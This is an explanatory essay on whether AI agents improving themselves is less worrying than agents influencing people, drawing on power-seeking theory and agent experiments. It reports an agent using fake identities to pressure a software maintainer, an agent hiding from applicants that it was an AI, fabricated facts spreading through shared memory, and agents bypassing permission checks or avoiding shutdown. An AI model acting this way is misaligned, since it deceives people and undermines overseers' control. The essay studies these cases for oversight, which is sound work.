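# Self-improvement by AI agents compared with influence over people and other agents

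## Two kinds of act and two meanings of power

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. An agent can become more able to reach its goal by improving itself, such as by picking up a skill, writing a tool, keeping notes or learning facts. It can also get people and other AI systems to act for it. Writers on the risks of advanced AI call both "power-seeking", but the two may not warrant the same degree of concern.

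Self-improvement can be mundane. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a bug-fixing agent that starts with only bash, a standard set of text commands for running a computer. After every step, the agent receives a short message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help. One tool it wrote was a file editor that printed a warning when it couldn't find the text to replace. The usual editing command, sed, gives no such warning, so an agent can wrongly assume that the file has changed. For a bug involving MARC files, a format for library records, the agent wrote a small program to display the files in readable form. These tools left the agent better equipped than when it started, and nobody else had to do anything differently.

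Language models can't physically clean a park, so when agents in AI Village, a project that sets a group of agents a common goal, had to get one cleaned, they looked for people to do it. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that they built a sign-up system, published articles about litter and collected 13 volunteer sign-ups. One volunteer said that an article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. Another cleaned a park in Philadelphia before the scheduled event. The account, which was written by a language model and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, also reports that the agents' formal requests for human helpers got no replies and that a human supporter on Tumblr did much of the publicity.

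The comparison between self-improvement and influence over others matters to anyone who has to judge from an agent's record whether it sought power in a worrying way. Neither the agent that writes itself an editor nor the agents that persuade people to pick up litter look alarming, but an editor works on any file, and an agent that can draw volunteers to a park may be able to draw them to something else. Flagging every new tool will produce too many false alarms, since writing tools is much of what a coding agent does. But a reviewer who flags only influence over others could miss an agent that had quietly built up far more ability than its task required.

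### Power to and power over

Part of the difficulty is that political theorists use the word "power" in two senses. *Power over* is the ability to get another party to do what it would not otherwise do. The political scientist Robert Dahl used similar wording, holding that A has power over B to the extent that A can do this. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will even against resistance.

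*Power to* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not anyone else is involved. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites as a classic statement of this meaning. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin made the same point from etymology, noting that "power" is related to the French and Latin verbs for "to be able". A castaway who learns to fish while alone on an island gains *power to* without gaining *power over* anyone.

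Under either meaning, power is usually an ability, and an agent can have an ability without using it. This makes it hard for a reviewer to judge an agent's power from a log, which records only what the agent did.

Theorists also disagree about how the two senses are related. Amy Allen and, in later work, Steven Lukes treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two phrases mean different things and that no single theory should try to cover both. This disagreement affects how we compare the two agents. If Allen is right, influence over others is part of a larger set of abilities, and we can ask whether that part is more dangerous than the rest. If Pitkin is right, the two kinds of power don't belong to a common set, and a reviewer needs a separate reason for worrying about each.

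Much of the writing on AI risk starts from something like "power to". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a loose working definition of power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales) adopts this definition and gives as examples money and technologies for computing and generating energy. The definition does not require a second party. By this standard, the file editor counts as a very small amount of power, because nearly any software task involves changing text. The reader for library records hardly counts, because it helps with only one kind of file. A list of people willing to turn out on a Saturday counts for more than either, at least while they remain willing.

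Bales discusses *power over* as one way humans might lose out to AI systems, then narrows the idea with an example from Allen. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. If the players consent, and the coach works to improve their skills and careers, it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales therefore keeps the word *domination* for illegitimate power over another party. Bales mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate, though one plausible sign is that its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it.

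Discussions of power-seeking also use the term *convergent instrumental goal*, which means something, such as money or better reasoning, that is useful for reaching a very wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the further claim that rational agents with most possible final goals tend by default to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the usefulness of power does not show that agents will pursue it, since an agent with several goals may be unwilling to sacrifice the others for one.

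### Gains an agent makes in itself

A *self-directed capability gain* is a lasting improvement that an agent makes to its own skills, tools, memory or knowledge. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes skills, which describe procedures, from tools, which are programs that the agent can call. For example, a written routine for finding a certain kind of bug is a skill, and a script that finds those bugs is a tool. Memory is what the agent has stored from earlier work and can look up later. Knowledge is what it has learned about the world, for instance by reading a manual, whether or not it has written it down.

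Researchers call an agent *self-evolving* when its own experience updates its memory, tools, workflows or weights (the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts) and so changes its later behaviour. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts this research by what changes. Some agents refine their weights with data they generated themselves. Others store experience, build and reuse tools, or rearrange the steps of their work. Refining the weights changes the language model itself, while the other methods change its *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working routine. Research on workflows also covers how several agents collaborate, so even this list of internal improvements includes some dealings with other agents.

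In SIGA, a system the survey describes, much of a coding agent can change while its model stays fixed. The agent operates a simulator, and between runs a separate process reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the agent's introduction to the task, stored procedures and skills. It keeps the versions that do best on validation tasks. In the main comparison the agent's tools stay the same, so any gain comes from these rewrites. Because a separate process improves the agent, one could argue about whether this is self-improvement, but the distinction makes little difference to someone judging what the whole system can do.

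How long a gain must last is a matter of degree. According to the survey, Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses its tools in later steps of the same bug fix, so its editor lasts beyond the step that produced it but perhaps not beyond the task. An agent that kept the same few lines of code for its next hundred tasks would gain much more from them. The survey also leaves out code that an agent delivers to its user. A finished repair is the agent's output and doesn't make the agent better at the next repair.

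### Five forms of influence

*Influence* means changing what people or other AI systems do, by persuasion, deception, coercion, payment or direction. It works through the target's own decisions, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish it from physically forcing a result. The paper defines persuasion, deception and coercion for experiments on agents that try to sway other agents, but its definitions also fit human targets fairly well.

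An agent persuades when it offers information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, so that the target comes to prefer the requested action. The article about dirty parks worked this way, if it had any effect. An agent deceives when it gives the target false information, which the target then acts on. Smith and colleagues point out that deception takes different abilities from persuasion, because the deceiver has to work out what the target cannot check and then keep a false story consistent. An agent coerces when it threatens and imposes penalties. The target may fully understand its situation and still dislike the action, but it complies to avoid something worse. When the target is itself an AI agent, the penalty might be the loss of a tool it needs or a poor score on its task.

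Payment and direction fall outside their scheme, but an agent with a budget and a staff will use both constantly. An agent pays when it offers a benefit in return for the action. Like coercion, this works on the target's incentives, but a target who refuses an ordinary offer is no worse off than before, unlike one who defies a threat. An agent directs when it instructs a party that already accepts its instructions, so it needs no new argument or offer.

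The company Andon Labs runs businesses in which agents do both. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent posted job listings, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. That agent also oversees sub-agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. At a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. Their wages count as payment, and any instructions Luna gives them after they start count as direction.

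Real acts tend to mix the forms. The trade outlet RetailWire reports that Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it reasoned that this would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones. Under the definition above, this is not deception, because a deceiver introduces something false and an omission introduces nothing. But most people who answer a job advertisement will assume that a human is hiring, and Luna left that assumption uncorrected because correcting it might have driven applicants away. In the research on agents playing hidden-role games that Smith and colleagues review, omission does count as a way of deceiving. A reviewer would do well to record both the wage and the failure to disclose.

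This does not make influence bad in itself. Smith and colleagues note that agents also influence each other when they negotiate to mutual benefit or correct each other's behaviour, and that people may well want them to do so.

### Acts that fit both lists

Some acts seem at first to belong on both lists. It helps to ask whether the agent's gain depends on another party doing something that party would not have done anyway. What the party would have done without the influence is the *baseline*, and much of the work of sorting these acts is identifying it.

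An agent that studies one person's weaknesses gains knowledge, but nobody's behaviour changes during the study itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a case in July 2026. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent researched the people who maintain an open-source software project, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters for the test, and it is not yet certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

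The classification here depends on what the knowledge is useful for. If the agent had read the project's rules for contributors, it would have learned something useful for any honest contribution. Facts about how a particular maintainer might be brought to give way are useful only if that maintainer then makes a different decision. Such research is therefore best treated as preparation for influence, even if the agent stops there. But the same profile page can serve either purpose, so a reviewer who sees only that the agent read it, and not the plan or the messages that followed, may be unable to tell which purpose it served.

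Copies and sub-agents are harder to classify. Carlsmith's list of things agents have reason to protect and promote includes other agents with sufficiently similar objectives, including copies. Seen that way, an agent that starts a copy of itself has increased its own capacity to act. But it is also giving orders to another AI system, which looks like direction. The baseline helps because it includes what the other agent would have done otherwise. If a sub-agent exists only because the agent started it, for a subtask that ends when the sub-agent does, there is nothing else it would have done. It works much like a tool, and starting it is a self-directed gain. If the other agent was already running on a job that someone else had given it, drawing it away from that job is influence.

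An agent can influence another agent even when both work for the same people. Smith and colleagues study agents that serve different people, such as two assistants negotiating a meeting time, and also pairs of research agents that a single team has assigned to one project. In such a pair, one agent can still steer the other away from a promising line of research. An agent can also influence its own copy. At first the copy only adds to the original's capacity, but once it has its own memory, or a person has given it new instructions, it has a course of its own that the original can divert it from.

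An agent that writes a note for its own later use has improved its memory. If other agents read the same store, the note can also change what they do. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives an example from AI Village, where agents were organising an event. The agent o3, which had the job of finding a venue, made up a budget, a phone and a contact list. The other agents tended to accept such claims without question and wrote them into their own memories. One of the organisers eventually told the agents, in a message AI Digest preserves, that an item in their memories was probably there because one of them had hallucinated it and all of them had recorded it.

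False beliefs spread and the work suffered, but nothing suggests that o3 was trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues study only deliberate influence, and by that standard this was an error. In the AISI case, by contrast, one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge. It offered to collaborate and gave instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left behind, which later agents found and used. Whether an entry in a shared store counts as influence therefore depends on who reads the store and whether the agent wrote the entry for those readers. The first is usually easy to establish because it depends on how the engineers set up the memory, but the second may take some investigation.

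Buying computing time is resource acquisition on any account, and Carlsmith names additional computing resources among the things a power-seeking system might go after. An ordinary purchase does not seem to be an exercise of power over the seller, although Dahl's definition, read literally, would count it as one because the seller hands over machine time it would otherwise have kept. A cloud company that posts a price has already decided to sell to whoever pays it, and if this agent had not bought the hour, another customer might have bought it on the same terms. If the agent instead pays an administrator to hand over time that the administrator would normally refuse, the payment changes the administrator's decision, and the act belongs under influence. An agent that breaks into a server and takes the time changes no one's mind, so on these definitions the theft is not influence, even though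 it can still do harm.

Whether either kind of act counts as power-seeking depends partly on whether the people in charge allowed it. Carlsmith uses the term for active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. That may do serious harm, but Carlsmith does not count it as power-seeking. It would count if the system hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith's longer list of examples includes both kinds of act, with backup copies and unauthorised capabilities next to impersonating people and causing people to do things for the system. Xia and colleagues told their agent to write tools, and the agents in AI Village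 recruited volunteers for a goal their organisers set, so neither case is power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense.

Working out what the people in charge have permitted can take some care. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). It still classed the approach to the maintainer as unsanctioned, and any other classification would be hard to justify. The consent of the people being influenced matters too. Andon Labs can let Luna hire staff, but it cannot agree on the applicants' behalf that they need not know an AI is hiring them. In the basketball example, the players themselves consented, and a coach with only the club's backing would have less justification.

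## Why improving oneself can count as gaining power

An agent that writes itself a file editor gains a little power on Carlsmith's loose definition, even though it gives no orders and misleads nobody. Several writers argue that we should expect such gains because agents with very different goals all have reason to become more capable. If they are right, a reviewer will see self-improvement in almost any capable agent and can infer little from it about the agent's ultimate goals.

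### The argument from better decisions

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them helps people with many different aims avoid trouble.

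Bostrom considers an agent that has a final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best. If the agent reasons better, it will predict the results of its actions more accurately and find plans it would have missed, so it will usually choose better. This holds for almost any goal. Bostrom imagines one agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. The first would benefit from a better surveying method, the second from a faster algorithm, and both from catching their own mistakes. Both therefore have an instrumental reason to improve their reasoning, meaning a reason to want the improvement as a means to their goals. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons.

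The same argument applies to information. The standard measure of its value is how much better the agent can expect to do with it than without it, if the agent decides as well as possible in both cases. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in either of two files and the agent has time to repair only one. Without further information, the agent succeeds half the time. A test that shows which file is at fault makes success certain, so the test is worth half as much as success. If the agent has time to repair both files, the test is worth nothing.

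### When an agent has no use for more intelligence

Bostrom puts several limits on the argument. The first is that knowledge has no instrumental value if it will never change a decision, and an agent need not care about understanding for its own sake.

Even a plain defect in reasoning may not be worth fixing. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often use this to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. But as Bostrom points out, an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone and saves some effort.

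Learning also has drawbacks, because it takes time and what the agent learns takes up storage and processing. Better technology has similar drawbacks, since the agent must obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up mental capacity it no longer needs. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

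An agent may also do better if others know that it is ignorant. Bostrom mentions strategic commitments, signalling and other parties' preferences as reasons for this. For example, a seller might let an agent bid in a sealed auction only if the agent cannot learn the rival bids. Some agents might also have final goals that involve not knowing certain facts.

The last limit matters most for comparing self-improvement with influence. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own, and may not care about acquiring them.

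### Getting others to do the thinking

Influence and ability can partly substitute for each other. Suppose an agent has to prepare a company's tax return. It can study the tax code or pay an accountant. The agent gains little by studying if the accountant is reliable and cheap, but much more if no accountant will take the job.

A restriction on one route therefore gives an agent more reason to take the other. If engineers wipe its memory after every task, it has more reason to ask people who already know the answers, and if they cut it off from people, it has more reason to learn. A reviewer who counts only one kind of act could mistake a shift to the other kind for a fall in the agent's efforts to gain power. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), which records a talk by Omohundro, gives a more fanciful example in which designers make a system feel nauseous whenever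 it tries to change its own source code, and the system responds by building proxy agents to run the improved computations. This thought experiment shows only that such a workaround is conceivable. Proxies that exist only for this purpose would be tools by the test in the previous section, but such a system could also turn to agents that already had work of their own.

Self-improvement is harder to stop than influence over people, because people can refuse to cooperate. An accountant can ask what the money is for, refuse the job or report the client. In the AISI hacking incident, the maintainer of the open-source project refused to approve the malicious code. Whenever an agent learns to do alone what it used to need a person for, that person loses a chance to stop it. So self-improvement can weaken human control even if the agent never influences anyone, which is probably the best reason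 not to treat it as harmless.

Self-improvement and influence can't always substitute for each other. No amount of reasoning would have let the agents in AI Village pick up litter themselves. Advice from others also has to be reliable, and an agent that knows nothing about tax will struggle to tell a good accountant from a bad one. Sometimes one kind of gain leads to the other. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's page on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, summarises the suggestion that an AI with strong AI-research skills might use them to give itself social skills. Likewise, an agent that can persuade people might convince its operators to give it better tools.

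### Where Bostrom expects a very high value

With these limits, Bostrom claims only that many agents will have some reason to want cognitive enhancement, and that how much they want depends on their goals and circumstances. He makes an exception for an agent that has fairly unbounded final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, a system that reasons far better than any human. An unbounded goal is one that the agent can always serve better with more resources, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future as it preferred, so it would value improving its own mind very highly.

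An agent that only has to fix a bug in an afternoon will soon run out of self-improvements worth making, and an agent that will be one of many equally capable systems can't expect to gain an advantage over the others. But a goal that looks bounded may not be bounded in practice. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps acquiring resources to check again and again that it really has 32. It has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

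### A formula for the power of one agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this discussion a mathematical form. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent in an environment. The agent is always in one of a finite number of situations, called states, and each action takes it to another state, perhaps with some element of chance. They define the POWER of a state, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, as

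POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state. R represents a goal by giving each state a reward, which is higher the better that state serves the goal. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what fraction of a reward's value remains after each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now. V(s, γ) is the largest total reward, after discounting for delay, that the agent could earn under R starting from s.

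Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. E is an average over the range of goals we think the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result on a convenient scale. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns this back into 1. POWER is therefore how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over goals, if it always acted perfectly.

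Suppose an agent manages a damaged file of library records. It can leave the file alone or delete it, and either choice is final. We don't know its goal, so we give each outcome a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent will choose the outcome with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. It collects that reward at every later step, and the fraction in front cancels the sum of the discount factors, so its POWER is 2/3 for any γ.

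An agent with a tool that lets it read and repair the records can choose among three outcomes. The highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average, so the agent's POWER is 3/4, which is 1/12 more than without the tool. With n outcomes, the average is n / (n + 1), because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. A fourth outcome would add 1/20 and a fifth 1/30, so each new option adds less than the one before.

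The formula would give the same rise if the agent had no tool but knew a librarian who would repair the file whenever asked. Other people are part of the environment in this model, which counts only the outcomes the agent can bring about. POWER alone therefore can't show whether self-improvement is less worrying than influence. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

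Their main results concern states with more options. If one state's options include a copy of another's and something more, then for any range of goals, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards among the states give the first state higher POWER than the second as give it lower. Under further conditions, moving towards the state with more options is also best for most goals. An agent that has been shut down has no options left, so in many of these models avoiding shutdown is best for most goals.

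The proofs assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts perfectly, conditions that real tasks and trained systems rarely meet, according to the paper. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the second assumption by extending the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting, such as the decision-maker's goal, could redirect it towards different outcomes.

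Even a perfect agent will not always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment with two first moves. One leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three outcomes. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. If the agent wants one of those two, going through the first state is a detour, so the move towards more POWER is best for only a third of goals. A coding agent takes a similar detour when it builds an elaborate tool for a repair it could have made directly.

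Counting options has another weakness, which David Thorstad describes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In his example, engineers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that going in is the best choice for most goals. If one replies that any sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same, then the number of options no longer helps much in predicting what the agent will do. Similarly, in the library file example, splitting "leave the file alone" into ten variants, each with its own random reward, raises POWER from 2/3 to 11/12, though the agent can do nothing new that anyone would care about. A reviewer who counted the tools in an agent's folder would run into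 the same problem.

### Better use of old options

V is the best that any course of action could achieve, so POWER is calculated as if the agent already makes perfect use of whatever it has. Learning to reason better doesn't change what the agent could in principle do, so it doesn't change the agent's POWER. Turner and colleagues recognise that this can be odd. One course of action open to you is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

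The bug-fixing agent that Xia and colleagues built started with bash. A perfect user of bash could have written the editor at any moment or made the same changes without it, so most of what the editor made possible was already part of the agent's POWER before it wrote the editor. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The library example avoided this limit by comparing an agent that had the tool with one that could not get it.

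An appendix to the paper gives a second version of the measure, which replaces the best possible course of action with the one the agent would actually follow, given what it knows. The example has five final outcomes, but two are almost impossible to find because each depends on one particular action out of astronomically many. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and averages 1/2. Once it learns to reach the three easy outcomes, it averages 3/4, and once it knows about all five, it averages 5/6. The original POWER is 5/6 throughout because the environment doesn't change.

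Which position is more powerful can also depend on what the agent knows. In the same example, the first branch leads to two easy outcomes, and the second leads to one easy outcome and the two hidden ones. The second branch has the higher POWER (3/4, compared with 2/3). But an agent that hasn't found the hidden outcomes can expect only 1/2 there, so it is better off on the first branch.

A reviewer can use both measures. If the original measure rises, outcomes that were out of reach have become reachable, for instance because someone gave the agent a password. If only the second measure rises, the agent has become better at using access it already had. Most of what people call learning is the second kind of change, which doesn't show up in a record of permissions.

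### When two gains cannot be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney avoids some of Turner's assumptions by describing an agent's position as the set of *lotteries* it can choose from. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent gains power when it can choose from a larger set, and Tarsney tests several meanings of "larger".

In the simplest case, the new set of lotteries contains everything in the old one and something more. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so it keeps every lottery it had and may gain others. Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as a way of getting more information out of evidence the agent already has, so the same result applies. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think it more likely than not to choose a position whose set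 of lotteries is strictly larger in this sense.

Most real choices involve trade-offs. An agent that spends an hour studying can't spend that hour on something else, so it gains some lotteries and loses others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

The proof uses a choice between two positions, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should take the first position, because it can rule the disaster out, while the second would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome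 should take the second, which gives that outcome a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position has more power in a sense that would let us predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goal.

Self-improvement and influence can differ in this way. Suppose an agent can either learn to check its own work, which removes the worst errors, or win over a senior official, which makes one ambitious result much more likely. We may not be able to say which adds more power until we know what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney allows an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let them bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. That position serves nearly every goal better than a weak one, although the drawbacks of reaching it may still be too great. The exception resembles Bostrom's special case and is less relevant to agents with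 many strong competitors.

### From what would help to what agents do

Bostrom argues that some things would help agents with many different goals, so many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims from each other and from a third, much stronger one, that many agents will pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

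Thorstad's objection seems to have less force against self-improvement than against influence. An agent that cares about other people has a strong reason not to coerce them, but no comparable reason to avoid improving itself, for example by reading a manual. We should therefore expect agents with good or bad values to improve themselves, so self-improvement is weak evidence of which values an agent has. Coercion and deception are better evidence of bad values, since a well-meaning agent would usually avoid them.

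Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from Turner's reassigned rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. People learn their values, and Thorstad thinks a capable AI system with reasonable training would learn its values too. How reassuring this is depends on how well training works, which the theorems don't address.

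The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical about self-improvement in particular. Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would probably do. As Thorstad reports, Gallow agrees that such an agent may tend to keep its options open. But Gallow finds no general tendency towards cognitive enhancement. If desires are random, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, whether or not they include self-improvement. Gallow even suggests a reason for the agent not to improve itself. It may not know what it will choose once it is more intelligent, and random desires slightly favour plans that leave less to chance.

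One reply is that we should ask how many of the best plans begin with self-improvement, rather than how two particular plans compare. Suppose an agent has ten moves to get a dial as close as possible to a target. The dial starts at zero, and each move turns it up one notch, turns it down one notch or leaves it where it is. The agent can also spend its first move building a lever, after which each turn moves the dial ten notches. The lever makes the agent's choices more effective, but it still has only three at each later step. If the target can be any whole number from −90 to 90, building the lever gets the agent closer for 150 of the 181 targets. Skipping it is better for 18, and the other 13 are ties.

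The reply works because these goals concern only where the dial ends up. Gallow's argument implies that the lever would lose its advantage if the agent might instead place a random value on every complete sequence of moves, with no tendency to value similar sequences alike. So the disagreement is largely about which goals to count as typical. People mostly give agents goals about results, such as a working program or a clean park. The reply seems right for goals like these, at least when the improvement takes little effort and the task is long enough to make up for that effort.

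### How much power intelligence brings

Even if agents have reason to become more intelligent, they may not gain much power by it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises this objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom attributes humanity's great physical power to a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain, but Davis notes that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse but nothing like our power over mice.

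*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, objects that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes. For instance, Bostrom never says that intelligence can be infinite or make a system omnipotent. This is fair, but Davis's point about proportion doesn't depend on those claims. That point also doesn't refute the argument from better decisions, which requires only that better reasoning helps to some extent. It does affect how worried we should be about a given improvement, and it is a reason not to infer an agent's power directly from its scores on reasoning tests.

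Davis also argues that running a machine faster only saves time. If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can if we are willing to wait ten times as long. That wait matters a good deal for agents, because much of what they do has a deadline or an opponent. For example, an agent can't use a security flaw it finds after engineers have repaired it. Turner's formula similarly accounts for delay through γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives nine steps later is worth only about 39% as much.

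In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one participant asked whether our ability to store knowledge and pass it on might explain human power better than general intelligence does. Another pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had almost none of our present capabilities, and that changes in intelligence since then can't account for the difference. A third replied that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did, so intelligence must have given them some advantage. If accumulated knowledge explains most of human power, an agent may gain more power from notes, tools and stored procedures than from better reasoning.

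## Measuring what an agent gains when it improves itself

Experiments on self-evolving agents show how much an agent can gain from changes to its scaffold while its language model stays the same. Some researchers have also tested how these agents respond to harmful requests, and found that the agents often refuse far fewer after the changes.

### How a self-evolving agent works

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the state of such an agent at step t as

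A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W)

Θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for workflows. An agent that only looks things up in a fixed set of documents is not self-evolving, because it never changes the documents.

The agent's state changes in a loop. The agent works on a task, leaving a record of its steps, and gets feedback, such as a list of passed and failed tests. Part of the system turns the record and feedback into candidate updates, perhaps a new note or a revised tool. A selection rule picks one update or none. If it picks one, the system stores it, and the agent begins the next task in a slightly different state.

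Chen and colleagues base their selection rule on an estimate of how useful an update is and on evidence that it is safe and authorised. An update can score well on usefulness without being safe or authorised. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two coding agents that both get round a permission check to finish a repair. One retains nothing from the episode, while the other earns a high score for the task, stores the trick as a skill and repeats the mistake in later work.

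How easily a gain can be measured also depends on which part of the agent's state changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse, while changes to the weights are slower but more stable. Because scaffold changes are easier to reverse, they are also easier to measure. An evaluator can delete a stored note, run the agent again and see what difference the note made.

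### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, which has a bash tool and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Over 80 rounds, it produces new versions of the agent and keeps the working ones in an archive.

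Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is random but favours agents that score well and have few descendants. If α is the share of benchmark tasks an agent has solved and n is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 given to a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become parents.

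A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code. The system tests the resulting child on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well, up to 200 for the strongest agents on one benchmark. A child that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. This was useful because scores fell twice in the line leading to the best agent.

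On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly ordinary edits. The agent gave itself an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. Like the editor in Live-SWE-agent, the line viewer mostly helped the agent use access it already had, since the description of its bash tool already explained how to print lines 10 to 25 of a file.

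Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
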